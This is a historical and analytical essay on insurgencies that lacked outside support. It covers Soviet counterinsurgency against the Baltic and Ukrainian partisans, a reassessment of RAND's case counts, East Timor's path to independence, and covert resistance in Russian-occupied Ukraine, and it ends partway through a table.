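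Finding the last few partisans took many soldiers and a lot of time. In April 1950 a force that began with 74 men and grew to more than a hundred hunted five Lithuanian partisans through a patch of brush and peat bog. One of the five shot several soldiers from a few metres away and escaped after each attack. The force took seven hours to kill all five, and by Reklaitis's count five soldiers were killed or wounded. The Soviet Union could sustain such losses almost indefinitely, but its commanders wanted a method that needed fewer troops and lost fewer of them.

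### Taking away the farms

Deportation was an old Soviet practice, and Zhukov offers a model of why it suits a government that can't tell guerrillas from villagers. Each side punishes the other's supporters, and civilians join whichever side makes them safer. Let ρ be how much punishment a side inflicts, and θ the share of it that hits real opponents. If the government (G) relies on punishment alone, it can defeat the rebels (R) only if

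ρ_G θ_G > ρ_R θ_R.

Suppose the rebels, who know their neighbours, punish the right person nine times in ten, and the government three times in ten. The government then has to punish people at more than three times the rebels' rate, and seven in ten of its victims are neutral. This gives neutral villagers a reason to take sides, and many will choose the rebels as the safer side.

A government can deport villagers without having to identify anyone. Deportation deprives both sides of local recruits, food and information, but the government can bring in soldiers and money from elsewhere. The rebels usually can't, so they lose more. Deportation should therefore do less damage to insurgents with a foreign sponsor than it did to the partisans, who had nothing to make up for the loss of a village.

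Zhukov tested the model on 17,171 attacks and operations in western Ukraine, 997 of which involved deportation. He grouped the government's operations by district and week, then compared rebel attacks in the twelve weeks after 957 cases with deportation to those after similar cases without it. Deportation substantially reduced attacks where the security forces had trouble identifying rebels. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the police reports, and commanders may have chosen certain districts for reasons they never recorded. Still, the result fits what the partisans needed to survive.

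Officials worked from lists of families to deport, but Moscow set quotas for how many. In September 1947 it ordered 20,000 families deported from western Ukraine, and local officials sent 26,644. In operations the next month, families of suspected rebels made up only 32 to 59 per cent of the households deported, and even these figures may be too high. Officials sent some families with sons in the Red Army to Siberia by mistake.

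Lithuania had a similar operation in May 1948. Stalin's order covered partisans' families and helpers, and Soviet troops loaded 39,766 people onto trains in one night. Nearly 10,000 others on the lists escaped, many because partisans had warned them. Partisan ambushes did little to stop the trains.

Collectivisation then made it harder for the remaining farmers to help the partisans. A family with its own land could hide a sack of grain or pass off a stranger as hired help. On a collective farm, the harvest went into a common store, managers recorded it, and other workers could see who came and went. Many farmers had resisted joining, but deportation frightened them into it. In Estonia, the share of farms in collectives rose from about 8 to 64 per cent in the month after the deportation of March 1949. Because deportation and collectivisation came together, it is hard to say which did more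 to cut the partisans' supplies.

Statiev (2010) stresses in *The Soviet Counterinsurgency in the Western Borderlands* that the authorities also tried to win people over, partly through land reform that gave poor peasants land taken from richer ones. Collectivisation undid much of this and gave the partisans a popular cause.

The UPA wasted some of that advantage. It attacked people who joined or worked for collective farms, many of them local peasants who had little choice. *Choosing Violence in Irregular Wars* uses declassified documents to argue that this campaign gradually turned the UPA's rural supporters against it, and that its leaders recognised the damage too late. Villagers therefore had fewer supplies and less reason to share them with the UPA.

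### Informers, amnesties and false partisans

The Soviet authorities also recruited local people into militias known as destruction battalions. Their members knew the area, but many were thieves or drunkards, and in Ukraine fear of the UPA kept others from joining. The battalions' main effect may have been political, because partisans increasingly killed fellow Lithuanians or Ukrainians, which made a war against an occupier look more like a civil war.

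Amnesties probably removed more fighters from the forests, at least early on. But the authorities often broke their promises and punished men who had surrendered. In western Ukraine, surrenders fell from 32 per cent of insurgent losses in 1945 to 16 per cent in 1946. Zhukov blames the broken promises, which drove some fighters to suicide rather than surrender. The share may also have fallen because the least committed fighters had already left.

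Some men who accepted amnesty became more useful to the security service than they would have been as prisoners. Major A. M. Sokolov, a specialist transferred from Ukraine to Lithuania in 1946, wanted to send groups disguised as partisans to find the real ones. Twelve of the eighteen members of his first group were thieves who avoided every task. They also wore the partisan badges wrongly and didn't know the slang. He therefore replaced such men with captured or amnestied partisans. The security service sometimes used threats or promises of a pardon to make them cooperate.

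A false group would stage a gun battle with Soviet troops to impress the villagers. Its members might then vanish and spread a rumour that most of them had died. A few "survivors" would return, ask for help and let their hosts introduce them to a real partisan unit. They could then call in the army or stay and report on the unit for months.

The service used the same trick on prisoners. In April 1950 a captured Lithuanian named Stankevičius refused to talk. His guards put him in a truck, pretended it had broken down and set off with him on foot. Men dressed as partisans pretended to shoot the guards, led him blindfolded through the woods and accused him of treason. To prove his loyalty, he told them what he knew. Soviet troops used the information to find a bunker and killed the five leaders inside.

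Informers made all of this easier. By February 1950 the security service was paying hundreds of them in Lithuania, and in 1953 it had nearly 500 apartments where it could ambush visiting partisans. Some informers were deportees who had agreed to spy in return for leaving Siberia.

The partisans responded by executing suspected traitors and warning villagers not to feed or speak to strangers. This protected them from some false groups, but a real partisan who arrived in a new district could no longer expect a meal. Reklaitis thinks this loss of trust crippled the movement.

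Not all Soviet officials agreed that using false UPA groups worked. In 1949 the military prosecutor for Ukraine complained that these groups, which had tortured and killed villagers, were making the war harder. Villagers often recognised the impostors by their speech. Zhukov argues more generally that Soviet leaders relied too much on force because they had no free press or voters to point out their mistakes.

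Scholars disagree about whether the Soviet Union won because of its brutality or in spite of it. The evidence on deportation suggests that some of the brutality worked, while random killing and broken amnesties probably prolonged the war. The Soviet Union could win despite such mistakes because it had far more troops and was willing to stay as long as necessary.

### The landings from the West

Western governments eventually sent some help. MI6 and the CIA trained émigrés and put them ashore or dropped them by parachute, mainly to gather intelligence. By then, Soviet security had penetrated the network that was supposed to receive them.

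One of the Soviets' most valuable agents was Juozas Markulis, a doctor whom Soviet forces had captured in the spring of 1945. He began working for them and rose to a leading position in the Lithuanian resistance. When MI6 sent the journalist Juozas Deksnys into Lithuania in May 1947, Deksnys went straight to Markulis, and the two set up the organisation that became MI6's main contact with the partisans. Soviet agents later captured Deksnys and made him work for them too.

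In 1950 another man, a Soviet agent code-named Gintautas, travelled to London and met exiled Lithuanian diplomats and British intelligence officers. They gave him codebooks, money and a pistol. On 10 December MI6 landed him and two radio operators on the Lithuanian coast. He left the operators in Kaunas and went on to Vilnius to report to Soviet security.

Kim Philby, a Soviet spy inside MI6, made matters worse. He later wrote about three groups that Britain had sent into Ukraine in 1949 and 1950, none of which was heard from again. How much he revealed about the Baltic operations is unclear. In 1956 Harry Carr, the MI6 officer responsible for the region, discovered that the KGB controlled his whole network in the Soviet Union.

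MI6 and Soviet security both wanted the partisans to fight less. MI6 needed them alive as sources of information, while Soviet security wanted to weaken them and keep luring in Western agents. MI6 put its own interests ahead of the partisans' goal of driving out the occupier, just as the Tibetans' sponsor put its interests ahead of theirs.

Most of the partisans' losses came before the landings began, so the landings can't explain why they lost. But the landings show why secret foreign help is dangerous without a safe place to receive it. The FLN could check a new arrival in Tunis, while the Lithuanians had to do so in a country full of informers.

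### What outlasted the defeat

Unlike the East Timorese, the partisans had no force left in the field when their occupier's politics changed. A few men stayed in hiding on their own. August Sabbe, often called the last Estonian partisan, died in 1978 while trying to escape KGB officers. The movement that led Lithuania to declare independence in March 1990 avoided violence and was made up of writers, academics and reform-minded communists.

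Those who credit the partisans point first to how they are remembered. According to *Journal of Soviet and Post-Soviet Politics and Society*, Soviet repression had nearly 400,000 victims and affected almost every family in western Ukraine, and memories of it helped create the later cult of the UPA. *The Ukrainian Insurgent Army*, a sympathetic history, reports that people in practically every western Ukrainian village put up monuments to the insurgents after independence. In 1999 Lithuania's parliament gave legal force to a declaration issued by the partisans' joint command in 1949.

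In 1989 about 80 per cent of Lithuania's inhabitants were Lithuanian, while Latvia was 52 per cent Latvian and Estonia about 62 per cent Estonian. Some Lithuanians believe that the partisans frightened Soviet settlers away in the 1940s, and that this later made it easier for Lithuania to be the first republic to declare independence. But Latvia and Estonia also had more heavy industry, which attracted workers from Russia for decades after the fighting stopped.

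The case against crediting the partisans with independence rests mostly on comparison. Latvia and Estonia had smaller insurgencies than Lithuania, and Belarus and Kazakhstan had nothing similar after the war, but all of them became independent in 1991. More than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence that December, including majorities in regions where the UPA was unpopular. The Soviet Union was collapsing because of its economy, Gorbachev's reforms and the power struggle in Moscow. The American refusal to recognise the annexation of the Baltic states dates from 1940, so the partisans cannot take credit for that either.

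The second view explains the timing much better. The memory of the war probably gave people in Lithuania and western Ukraine another reason to demand full independence rather than more autonomy. It is hard to show that the partisans were necessary for this, since the deportations would have left bitter memories even if nobody had fought.

### Whether RAND should have counted these wars

RAND left these four wars out of its 89 cases, along with 47 other conflicts, mostly because it thought they would reveal little about how insurgencies end. In RAND's data, insurgents without outside support won one of 17 cases, or 5.9 per cent. If the four Soviet wars are added as government wins over unsupported insurgents, that falls to one of 21, or 4.8 per cent.

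This change is small compared with the uncertainty. With one win in 17, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 29 per cent, and with one in 21 its upper end is still about 24 per cent. The four wars were also fought against the same occupier at the same time, so they are not really independent. Counting them as one war gives one win in 18.

The omission matters more for wars against occupiers. Among the fourteen examined earlier, insurgents won eight and occupiers won three. Adding these four occupier victories brings the totals to eight and seven. Zhukov (2012) describes Russia as one of the most successful modern counterinsurgents, despite its setbacks in Afghanistan and Chechnya. A sample that omits several of Russia's victories will make occupiers look weaker than they were.

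There are good reasons to include all four. They were sustained campaigns by organised groups and killed enough people to be on Fearon and Laitin's list. They also count as unsupported despite the Western landings, because RAND counted outside support only if it made a material difference. These wars were the same kind of conflict as other insurgencies, but there is reason for caution in applying the result elsewhere, because they were the last stage of a world war and few governments today could deport people on Stalin's scale.

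RAND's dates may have made these insurgencies look less important. The appendix gives 1946–1948 for Estonia, 1946–1947 for Latvia, and 1946–1950 for both Lithuania and Ukraine, which leaves out the heaviest fighting. Statiev dates the insurgencies from 1944 to 1953, which makes them about as long as RAND's typical case. RAND usually counts from the founding of the insurgents' organisation, which for the UPA would be 1942. The later end dates are more debatable, since only a few hundred fighters remained in Lithuania by 1952. Adding these four wars to the fourteen gives a median length of 12 years for wars against an occupier, whether RAND's dates or Statiev's are used.

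A bigger problem is that these four are only part of the appendix. Choosing them because they show unsupported insurgents losing would bias the result, just as leaving them out may have. The appendix also lists the National Resistance Army, which took power in Uganda in 1986 with little foreign help. Adding it as an unsupported win would make the record two in 22, or 9 per cent, which is higher than RAND's original figure. A fair recalculation would have to classify all 51 omitted wars.

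## East Timor: a resistance without arms from abroad that gained independence

East Timor is the strongest counter-example to the pattern in the Soviet borderlands, where partisans without foreign help lost everywhere. No government armed the East Timorese fighters or gave them a base, and by the mid-1990s they numbered fewer than 200. They never defeated the Indonesian army, but Indonesia, which had invaded in 1975, withdrew in 1999 after the inhabitants voted for independence, the fighters' goal. RAND classifies the outcome as mixed, so East Timor is not the one win it counts among 17 insurgencies without outside support.

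### The invasion

East Timor covers the eastern half of an island and borders only Indonesian West Timor. The nearest city outside Indonesia, Darwin in northern Australia, is about 700 kilometres away by sea. The resistance had many places to hide in mountains that rise to almost 3,000 metres, but it had no friendly border to cross. Indonesia had about 200 times as many people as East Timor, according to Dissent's *The Military Situation in East Timor* (1977). China outnumbered the Tibetans by roughly the same ratio.

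Portugal began to give up its colonies after the 1974 coup in Lisbon. In August 1975 two East Timorese parties fought a short civil war, and the winner, the left-wing Fretilin, declared independence on November 28. Indonesian troops already held several border areas. On December 6, Indonesian President Suharto told US President Gerald Ford in Jakarta that he might have to take drastic action. Ford replied, "We will understand and will not press you on the issue," according to *The History of the Conflict*, part of the final report of East Timor's truth commission (CAVR). The next morning, Indonesia attacked Dili, the capital, by sea and air.

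Indonesia also controlled the coast, and a ship carrying rifles would have had even less chance of landing than the United Nations envoy who tried to meet Fretilin's leaders on the southern shore in January 1976. Indonesian forces bombed the possible landing sites and threatened to sink the Portuguese warship that was going to carry him. Australia shut down the Darwin radio link that the two sides were using to arrange the meeting, and the meeting never took place.

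Fretilin sent three ministers abroad just before the invasion to find allies and weapons. China and several newly independent African states recognised its government, but none of them got arms to the island. Tanter (2022) describes the exiled leadership in Mozambique, which was politically useful but thousands of kilometres from the fighting. In August 1977 the leaders in the mountains accepted that no help was coming and adopted a policy of self-reliance, although their own information minister thought independence was impossible that way.

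### From 10,000 fighters to a few hundred

Fretilin's armed wing, Falintil, started with about 10,000 troops, of whom 2,500 had served in the Portuguese army. They had Portuguese rifles and plenty of ammunition. Like the Baltic partisans, they began with arms left behind by a departing army and had no one to resupply them.

Fretilin's fighters did well at first. By the end of 1976 Indonesia held the towns and had limited control of the main roads, but much of the interior was beyond its reach. Dissent put the occupying force at 30,000 to 40,000 troops and called the war a stalemate. An Indonesian general had estimated in April that only 3,000 Fretilin fighters remained, but that his side had captured just 5,000 of their 15,000 weapons.

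Perhaps 300,000 civilians, nearly half the population, had fled to the mountains. Fretilin settled many of them in bases guarded by troops, where they farmed, ran schools and attended political classes. The bases resembled Mao's, but Mao had warned that small countries had little chance of fighting this way. Defending the civilians also left fewer fighters free to attack.

Fretilin's president, Francisco Xavier do Amaral, wanted to let most of the civilians surrender and continue the resistance from the towns. Others believed that a social revolution required keeping civilians in the mountains. In September 1977 Amaral's opponents deposed and imprisoned him, then began a purge that included public executions.

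By then Indonesia had begun its main offensive. By the commission's count, the number of battalions in action rose from between three and five in July 1977 to 17 in August. Soldiers burned crops and shot livestock, and aircraft bombed farmland as well as military positions. People who had to keep moving couldn't plant food. Indonesia overran the bases one by one, and the last, on Mount Matebian in the east, fell on November 22, 1978. On December 31 soldiers fatally wounded Nicolau Lobato, Amaral's successor. The army declared East Timor "pacified" in March 1979.

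For the first few years, outside states mattered mainly because they helped Indonesia. The United States supplied the Bronco ground-attack aircraft that bombed the mountains, and in January 1978 it announced the sale of 16 fighter jets and a rifle factory. Australia provided helicopters and transport aircraft.

The Indonesian army put more than 300,000 people into camps to cut the guerrillas off from civilian help, as the Soviet authorities had done with deportation and collective farms. In many camps, people could go no farther than about 300 metres to plant or gather food. Famine followed, and Indonesia did not let international relief agencies begin emergency work until late 1979. Falintil had several hundred fighters left, in scattered groups that often didn't know the others existed.

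### Counting the dead

In *The Profile of Human Rights Violations in Timor-Leste, 1974 to 1999*, Romesh Silva and Patrick Ball calculated the truth commission's minimum estimate of 102,800 conflict-related deaths, give or take 12,000. This was about a sixth of the population at the 1970 census. The estimate includes 18,600 killings of civilians and 84,200 deaths from hunger and illness above the peacetime level, but excludes combatants. Earlier estimates of deaths under the occupation ranged from 40,000 to more than 200,000.

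The commission had three sources: testimony from 7,669 people, a survey of 1,396 randomly chosen households, and a census of about 319,000 graves in public cemeteries. To estimate the killings, Silva and Ball compared the testimony with the graves. If one list has n₁ victims, another has n₂, and m victims are on both, the total is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m.

For example, if one list has 300 victims, the other has 200, and 60 are on both, the estimate is 1,000. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a victim more likely to be on the other. If it does, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

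The estimate of extra deaths from hunger and illness starts with the household survey, which implied 143,700 deaths between 1975 and 1999, and subtracts the deaths expected at the peacetime rate. That rate is the death rate from these causes in 1972–1974, 3.1 per 1,000 people a year. The main weakness is that the survey could count only deaths that somebody was still alive to report. Whole families died in the late 1970s, so the figure for those years is almost certainly too low. The same problem may also make the peacetime rate too low, which would raise the estimate of extra deaths.

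Silva and Ball also tried to correct for forgotten deaths. Their model estimates 103,000 extra deaths from hunger and illness, with an upper limit of 183,300 that they consider improbable. Adding the killings to that upper limit gives about 202,000 deaths, close to the 200,000 that campaigners often cited. The minimum is better supported, but the true total was probably higher.

Witnesses blamed the Indonesian military and police for 58 per cent of the killings they reported to the commission, and Indonesia's East Timorese auxiliaries for 32 per cent. They blamed resistance groups for 30 per cent, many of them in 1975. The shares overlap because some killings involved more than one group.

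### A force that only had to survive

Only three members of Fretilin's Central Committee were still free in the east in early 1979. One of them, Xanana Gusmão, spent the next two years looking for other survivors, and in March 1981 he held a conference to reorganise the resistance. Falintil gave up holding territory. Its remaining fighters would spread across the country in small groups, helped by hidden supporters in the towns and villages.

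Indonesia tried to finish off the guerrillas a few months later with an operation known as the "fence of legs". About 12,000 soldiers and at least 60,000 civilians, most of them forced to take part, walked across the eastern part of the country in long lines to drive the guerrillas into a trap. The lines caught many civilians but few fighters. Some groups slipped through at night, and some of the East Timorese in the line let them pass. One guerrilla remembered stepping on a man in the line, who told him to go away.

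Fearon and Laitin's model helps explain why a smaller force could have a better chance. In that model, the rebels' chance of eventually winning is p_R / (p_R + p_G), where p_R and p_G are the rebels' and the government's yearly chances of a winning shock. Suppose the occupier's politics have a 4 per cent chance each year of changing in the rebels' favour. An army that holds territory and has a 20 per cent chance each year of being destroyed will win one time in six. If it scatters and cuts that risk to 2 per cent, it will win two times in three, even though it can no longer win a battle. This assumes that the chance of political change doesn't depend on how hard the rebels fight, and that someone can turn the change into independence, which guerrillas in the mountains couldn't do alone.

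Gusmão therefore needed civilians to do more than supply food. In 1982 he secretly met the head of the Catholic Church in East Timor, Martinho da Costa Lopes, who urged him to unite with Fretilin's old rivals from the civil war. Gusmão later appealed for the movement to add political and diplomatic fronts to the armed one and to include people who didn't want to join any party (quoted in Niner 2013, *the new reaction xanana and paulino*). Fretilin dropped Marxism-Leninism in 1984, after Gusmão overcame an attempted coup by hardliners. In late 1987 a broader council took over the leadership, and Falintil became the army of the whole movement rather than of one party.

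The clandestine front worked through village cells of four to seven people. It carried messages, hid fighters and gathered information, sometimes from East Timorese who worked for Indonesia. The army responded by placing an informer in each group of ten to fifteen families. Many suspects disappeared, and in Ainaro soldiers threw prisoners from a cliff and told their families they had gone to Jakarta. But unlike those in Lithuania, the informers didn't destroy the network. One likely reason is the Church, which Indonesia never controlled and which could get letters out of the country when almost nobody else could.

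By the mid-1990s Falintil had fewer than 200 fighters, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Centro Chega's *Perlawanan* (2025), an account of the resistance from the truth commission's report, describes how Falintil rebuilt after 1987, so the low number does not necessarily mean that the whole movement was shrinking. The fighters could do Indonesia little military harm, but they made its claim to have pacified the territory look false. Until late 1992 they also protected Gusmão, who led all three fronts.

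### Diplomacy without a state

José Ramos-Horta, one of the three ministers who had left before the invasion, represented the resistance abroad for most of the next 24 years. The UN accepted him as a spokesman for the East Timorese in December 1975, and the Security Council unanimously called on Indonesia to withdraw. *References to Colonialism, Colonial, and Imperialism* (Barranger, 2021), a collection of passages from the commission's report, lists eight General Assembly resolutions on East Timor between 1975 and 1982.

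None of this put real pressure on Indonesia, and support at the UN declined. The last resolution passed in 1982 by only 50 votes to 46, with 50 abstentions. It asked the secretary-general to consult the parties, and he began talks between Portugal and Indonesia the next year. The talks achieved little for more than a decade.

The resolutions still had legal value. The UN never recognised the annexation, so in its view Portugal remained the administering power and the East Timorese still had a right to decide their future. Portugal took this role more seriously over time, and after it joined the European Community in 1986 it could raise the issue whenever the Community dealt with Indonesia. Activists in other countries also kept drawing attention to the issue. *The National Liberation Struggle in Timor-Leste* (2021) includes studies of the solidarity movements in Canada and Australia, whose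 governments had good relations with Jakarta.

Unlike the state support the mujahideen received, this diplomatic support gave the fighters no bullets, food or place to rest. It helped them by making the occupation more damaging to Indonesia's government, which it could do only if the outside world knew what was happening.

### From Santa Cruz to the referendum

In 1989 Indonesia opened East Timor to more visitors, apparently confident that it had won. On November 12, 1991, thousands of people marched to the Santa Cruz cemetery in Dili to honour a young man who had died in a clash at a church two weeks earlier. Soldiers opened fire on the crowd, and Indonesia first admitted 19 deaths and later about 50, while activists listed 271 dead. The British journalist Max Stahl filmed the shooting, hid the tape in a grave and had it smuggled out.

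The film influenced the foreign response more than the number of deaths did. Indonesian troops had massacred people near Lacluta during the fence of legs in 1981. The Church put the toll at 500 and Indonesia put it at 70, but there were no pictures and the foreign response was slight. After Santa Cruz, the US Congress cut off money for training Indonesian officers, and East Timor became a regular subject in Western parliaments and newspapers. Yet the Santa Cruz massacre barely appears in the truth commission's statistics, and the commission's household survey contained no report of it.

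Indonesian soldiers captured Gusmão in November 1992. He continued to lead the movement from prison in Jakarta, where Indonesian democracy activists and foreign diplomats could reach him more easily than in the mountains. Pedro Nunes, the secretary of the clandestine front, died after his capture in June 1995. In 1996 Ramos-Horta and Carlos Belo, the bishop of Dili, won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The change in Indonesia's politics began outside East Timor, with the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which wrecked Indonesia's currency and forced it to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Protests and riots spread, and Suharto resigned in May 1998 after 32 years in power. His successor, B. J. Habibie, saw East Timor as an expensive obstacle to better relations with the countries whose money he needed. He first offered autonomy. In January 1999 his government announced that if the East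 Timorese rejected this, it would let East Timor leave Indonesia.

Indonesia and Portugal signed an agreement in May under which the UN would hold the vote but Indonesia would remain responsible for security. Militias backed by the Indonesian army attacked independence supporters throughout the campaign. More than 98 per cent of registered voters still voted on August 30, and 78.5 per cent of them chose independence by rejecting autonomy.

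After the UN announced the result on September 4, the militias and the army burned towns and drove about 250,000 people into West Timor. Silva and Ball estimate about 2,600 killings in 1999, more than in any other year of the conflict. Gusmão ordered Falintil to stay in its camps. The order was hard on fighters whose families were in danger, but if they had fought, Indonesia could have described the violence as a civil war that only its army could stop.

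Indonesia then came under the international pressure it had not faced in 1975. The United States suspended military ties, and the IMF and the World Bank warned that their lending was at risk. On September 12 Habibie agreed to admit a foreign force. Australian-led troops under a UN mandate landed on September 20. *East Timor* (Magalhães, 2004) reports that the last Indonesian soldier left on October 31 and describes the country they left as almost completely destroyed. The UN governed the country until independence in May 2002.

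### With or without outside states

East Timor had no arms from abroad and no sanctuary, but it did have Portugal, a legal claim that the UN upheld, exiles who could travel and speak, and sympathetic voters in countries that mattered to Indonesia. The occupier also depended on foreign loans and weapons. A comparison with other territories suggests which of these differences counted:

| Territory | Arms from abroad | Sanctuary | UN support for self-determination | Occupier sensitive to Western pressure | Did the occupier leave? |
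|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Yes | Yes | From 1960 | Yes | In 1962 |
| Tibet | Yes, for some years | Yes, for some years | One resolution, in 1961 | No | No |
| Lithuania | Almost none | No | None | No | In 1991, long after the fighting |
| West Papua | Very little | Involuntary, in Papua New Guinea | The UN accepted Indonesian rule in 1969 | Yes | No |
| East Timor | No | No | From 1975 | Yes | In 1999 |

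Tibet's resistance failed to win independence even though it received weapons from abroad, which East Timor's did not. Both peoples were outnumbered by about 200 to one, so neither numbers alone nor a lack of weapons can explain why China stayed in Tibet while Indonesia left East Timor.

West Papua is the more useful comparison because it had the same occupier and the same opportunity when Suharto fell. In 1969 Indonesia had about a thousand hand-picked Papuans vote to join it, and the UN accepted the result. No former colonial power then spoke for West Papua as Portugal did for East Timor. Indonesia offered the Papuans special autonomy in 2001 but no referendum. Legal status is a plausible part of the explanation, but the territories also differed in other ways. West Papua has one of the world's largest gold and copper mines, and Indonesian nationalists had claimed it since Indonesia's independence.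 UCDP's *Indonesia*, a summary of the East Timor war from Uppsala University, adds that Indonesia had feared from the start that an independent East Timor would encourage other separatists, which gave it a reason to refuse the next separatist movement.

Arguably, East Timor won without the help of outside states. Foreign governments did little for the East Timorese for sixteen years, and some of them armed Indonesia. The resistance survived on its own food and recruits. Its decisive opportunity came when Suharto fell because of an economic crisis and protests by Indonesians, not because of anything East Timor's supporters abroad had done.

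The events of September 1999 are the best argument against that view. The East Timorese had survived, waited for the occupier's politics to change and won a vote, but the Indonesian army still burned the country and expelled a third of its people. Falintil couldn't have stopped the army, but other governments did, by threatening to withhold money from Indonesia and then sending troops after it reluctantly agreed. The vote had also needed Portugal to sign the agreement for it and the UN to run it.

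East Timor therefore won independence through foreign governments, but without the kind of help that RAND counts as support. Its record shows that insurgents can do without foreign arms and a sanctuary, at least if they can survive for decades and bear terrible losses. Gusmão's fighters kept the claim to independence alive, but they needed foreign governments to enforce it.

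## Russian-occupied Ukraine since 2022: resistance under digital surveillance

Ukrainians under Russian occupation can send a photograph to Kyiv in seconds, while the East Timorese relied on priests to carry letters out of the country, but Russian security services monitor the network the Ukrainians use. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed the forces that took parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that year. Since its full-scale invasion in February 2022, it has occupied more of those two regions and much of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia in the south. Resisters there have a friendly government and its army across the front line, which neither the Lithuanians nor the East Timorese had. The war continues, and the two armies will largely decide its outcome, so it is too early to count this case as a win or a loss.

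### From street protests to secret reports

*Resistance Under Occupation in Ukraine* (Abibok, 2026) reports that in the first days of the invasion, people in the south went to recruitment offices to ask for weapons, but the offices were closed. They protested in the streets instead. Russian forces suppressed the protests and abducted, tortured and killed local leaders. Armed groups then began attacking soldiers, occupation officials and Ukrainians who worked for them. *Behind the lines* (2025), by ACLED, an organisation that collects reports of political violence, found that these groups were most active in 2022, especially before the referendums that Russia staged that September to annex four regions.

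Peaceful protest continued less publicly. Yellow Ribbon, a movement that began in 2022, asks volunteers to photograph ribbons, flags and other Ukrainian symbols in occupied towns. Zla Mavka, a women's group from Melitopol, claims to have put laxatives in Russian soldiers' food. The researcher Jade McGlynn said in a Meduza interview, *Ukrainian resistance to occupation has gone underground after years of brutal repression* (2026), that some visible defiance was still possible in 2022 and 2023, but that this changed after Ukraine's failed counteroffensive.

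McGlynn also wrote *Thresholds of Survival* for CSIS, an American think tank. She concludes that most militarily important resistance is now secret intelligence work. Civilians report the positions of troops, ammunition or ships, and Ukrainian forces use the reports to choose targets. Sabotage also continues, mostly through small attacks on vehicles and railway equipment. ACLED judges that sabotage alone can't seriously hinder the war effort, because Russia quickly repairs most of the damage to its railways and reroutes trains.

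An informant can live at home and keep a job, so he doesn't need to hide in a forest or rely on farmers for food. The deportations and collective farms that starved out the partisans in this part of Europe after 1944 would do him less harm. But his reports have military value only because an army across the front can act on them.

The value of information from the resistance is hard to check. Ukraine's special forces told the Kyiv Independent (2026) that it was as important as information from satellites and aircraft, but they declined to discuss operational details. When a depot burns, outsiders usually can't tell whether a resident, a drone or a satellite found it.

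### How Kyiv directs the resistance

Ukraine had prepared for an occupation in some places. Mariupol had cells with coordinators appointed before the invasion, according to *The Trap Closes* (2026), an article from the Estonian research institute ICDS. Within months, Russian forces had screened around 150,000 residents. The connections between the cells became a weakness because each member the Russians caught could lead them to others. Resisters who didn't know one another and took instructions from Ukrainian-held territory survived better.

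In what CSIS calls the puzzle system, analysts in free Ukraine decide what they need to know, and coordinators pass each agent a narrow task. The analysts then put the answers together. If Russia catches one agent, the others should remain hidden. But agents can't warn or help one another, and an agent who loses touch with the coordinator is alone.

The main official framework for the resistance, Rukh Oporu (Resistance Movement), belongs to Ukraine's special forces. Military intelligence (HUR) and the domestic security service also work with people under occupation. These services can supply money and clean phones through hidden caches. Agents who send photographs don't use up ammunition, so they need far less than the FLN or the mujahideen did. The leadership directs them from free Ukraine, where it is as safe as the FLN's was in Tunis, but the agents can't easily cross the front line to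 rest or train.

That direction is not always careful. In October 2024, HUR announced that a car bomb in occupied Zaporizhzhia had killed a judge accused of treason. The bomb had gone off under an empty car, and the judge appeared unharmed the next day. Abibok reports that within a couple of days Russian forces seized two local people, who were still awaiting sentence in May 2026. She blames HUR's public boasting for their arrest.

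Foreign help has caused a similar dispute. The Kyiv Independent's *A secret program, 'suicidal' missions, and death, torture in occupied Ukraine* reports that Canada and later Britain funded a programme to support Yellow Ribbon and Zla Mavka. A reporter posing as a volunteer could sign up through an unencrypted chatbot in 13 minutes and skip most of the safety advice. In late 2022 Yellow Ribbon's spokesman said that at least 30 participants had been arrested or suffered something similar, and that some had died. The movement now says he meant Ukrainians in general and that it knows of only isolated detentions among its own activists. The communications firm that ran the programme denies that its work led to arrests, torture or deaths. Some of the worst allegations come from a Ukrainian military dossier that the newspaper couldn't verify, but public court records show several arrests. British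 funding stopped after critics raised concerns about safety, staffing and cost.

ICDS argues that donors prefer to fund visible protest over intelligence work, which leaves nothing to show them when it succeeds.

### How Russia controls the population

Russian control begins with filtration, the screening of civilians. Officers check documents, search phones and question people about their contacts, sometimes using lists of activists, journalists and teachers drawn up before the invasion. At first, treatment depended on the unit in charge. McGlynn told Meduza about two Baptist pastors in the Kharkiv region. Russians in Balakliia tortured one because they often believe Baptists are American spies, but the other, in Izium, could still deliver aid and pass through some checkpoints.

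SCEEUS's *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine* describes Russian policy in the occupied territories in 2025 as more centralised, harsher and better coordinated than before. Anyone who wants a SIM card must register biometric data, and internet traffic passes through equipment that lets the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, access it. In September 2025 Russia introduced Max there, an app that combines messaging, banking and public services. Encryption can hide what a message says, but the authorities may still notice that a phone is sending encrypted messages and look more closely at its owner.

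The authorities also use passports to control people. Residents need Russian papers for healthcare, work and property, and by September 10, 2025 those in the four regions annexed in 2022 had to take a Russian passport, leave, or be treated as foreigners. But a Russian passport also lets its holder travel. ACLED thinks members of Atesh, a partisan group from Crimea, probably use theirs to enter Russia unnoticed. According to CSIS, Artem Timofeev, a man from Donetsk, used a Russian passport while organising logistics for Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on bombers deep inside Russia.

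The risk of detention makes surveillance more frightening. The UN's human rights office counted at least 15,250 civilians detained between February 2022 and August 2025, and 92 per cent of the former detainees it studied reported torture or ill-treatment. Prison sentences for terrorism or treason run from 10 to 30 years, often for little more than reposting Ukrainian news.

Millions of people have left the occupied territories since 2014, and Russia has brought in settlers. ICDS reports that Russia has forcibly taken nearly 20,000 children to Russia or territory it controls. Many of the adults most likely to resist were probably among those who left, which would reduce resistance even without digital surveillance.

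### Counting what people try to hide

ACLED has recorded more than 1,200 acts of sabotage, including failed attempts, by both sides since 2022. Almost 700 were anti-Russian attacks inside Russia and around 400 took place in unoccupied Ukraine, so at most about a hundred were in the occupied territories. Attacks there were frequent in 2022 and fell in 2023 and 2024. An ACLED analyst quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's shadow war behind enemy lines is picking up* (2025) said Russia's crackdown had worked in those two years. But ACLED recorded 37 incidents there in 2025 by November 14, more than in either of the previous two years.

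The pattern differs by region. Most of the table below comes from ACLED's sabotage report and its study of assassinations, ACLED's *Personal payback* (2025):

| Region | Recorded resistance | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Kherson | Many assassination attempts in 2022 and few later | Russia left the city of Kherson in November 2022, and some attackers may have been based there |
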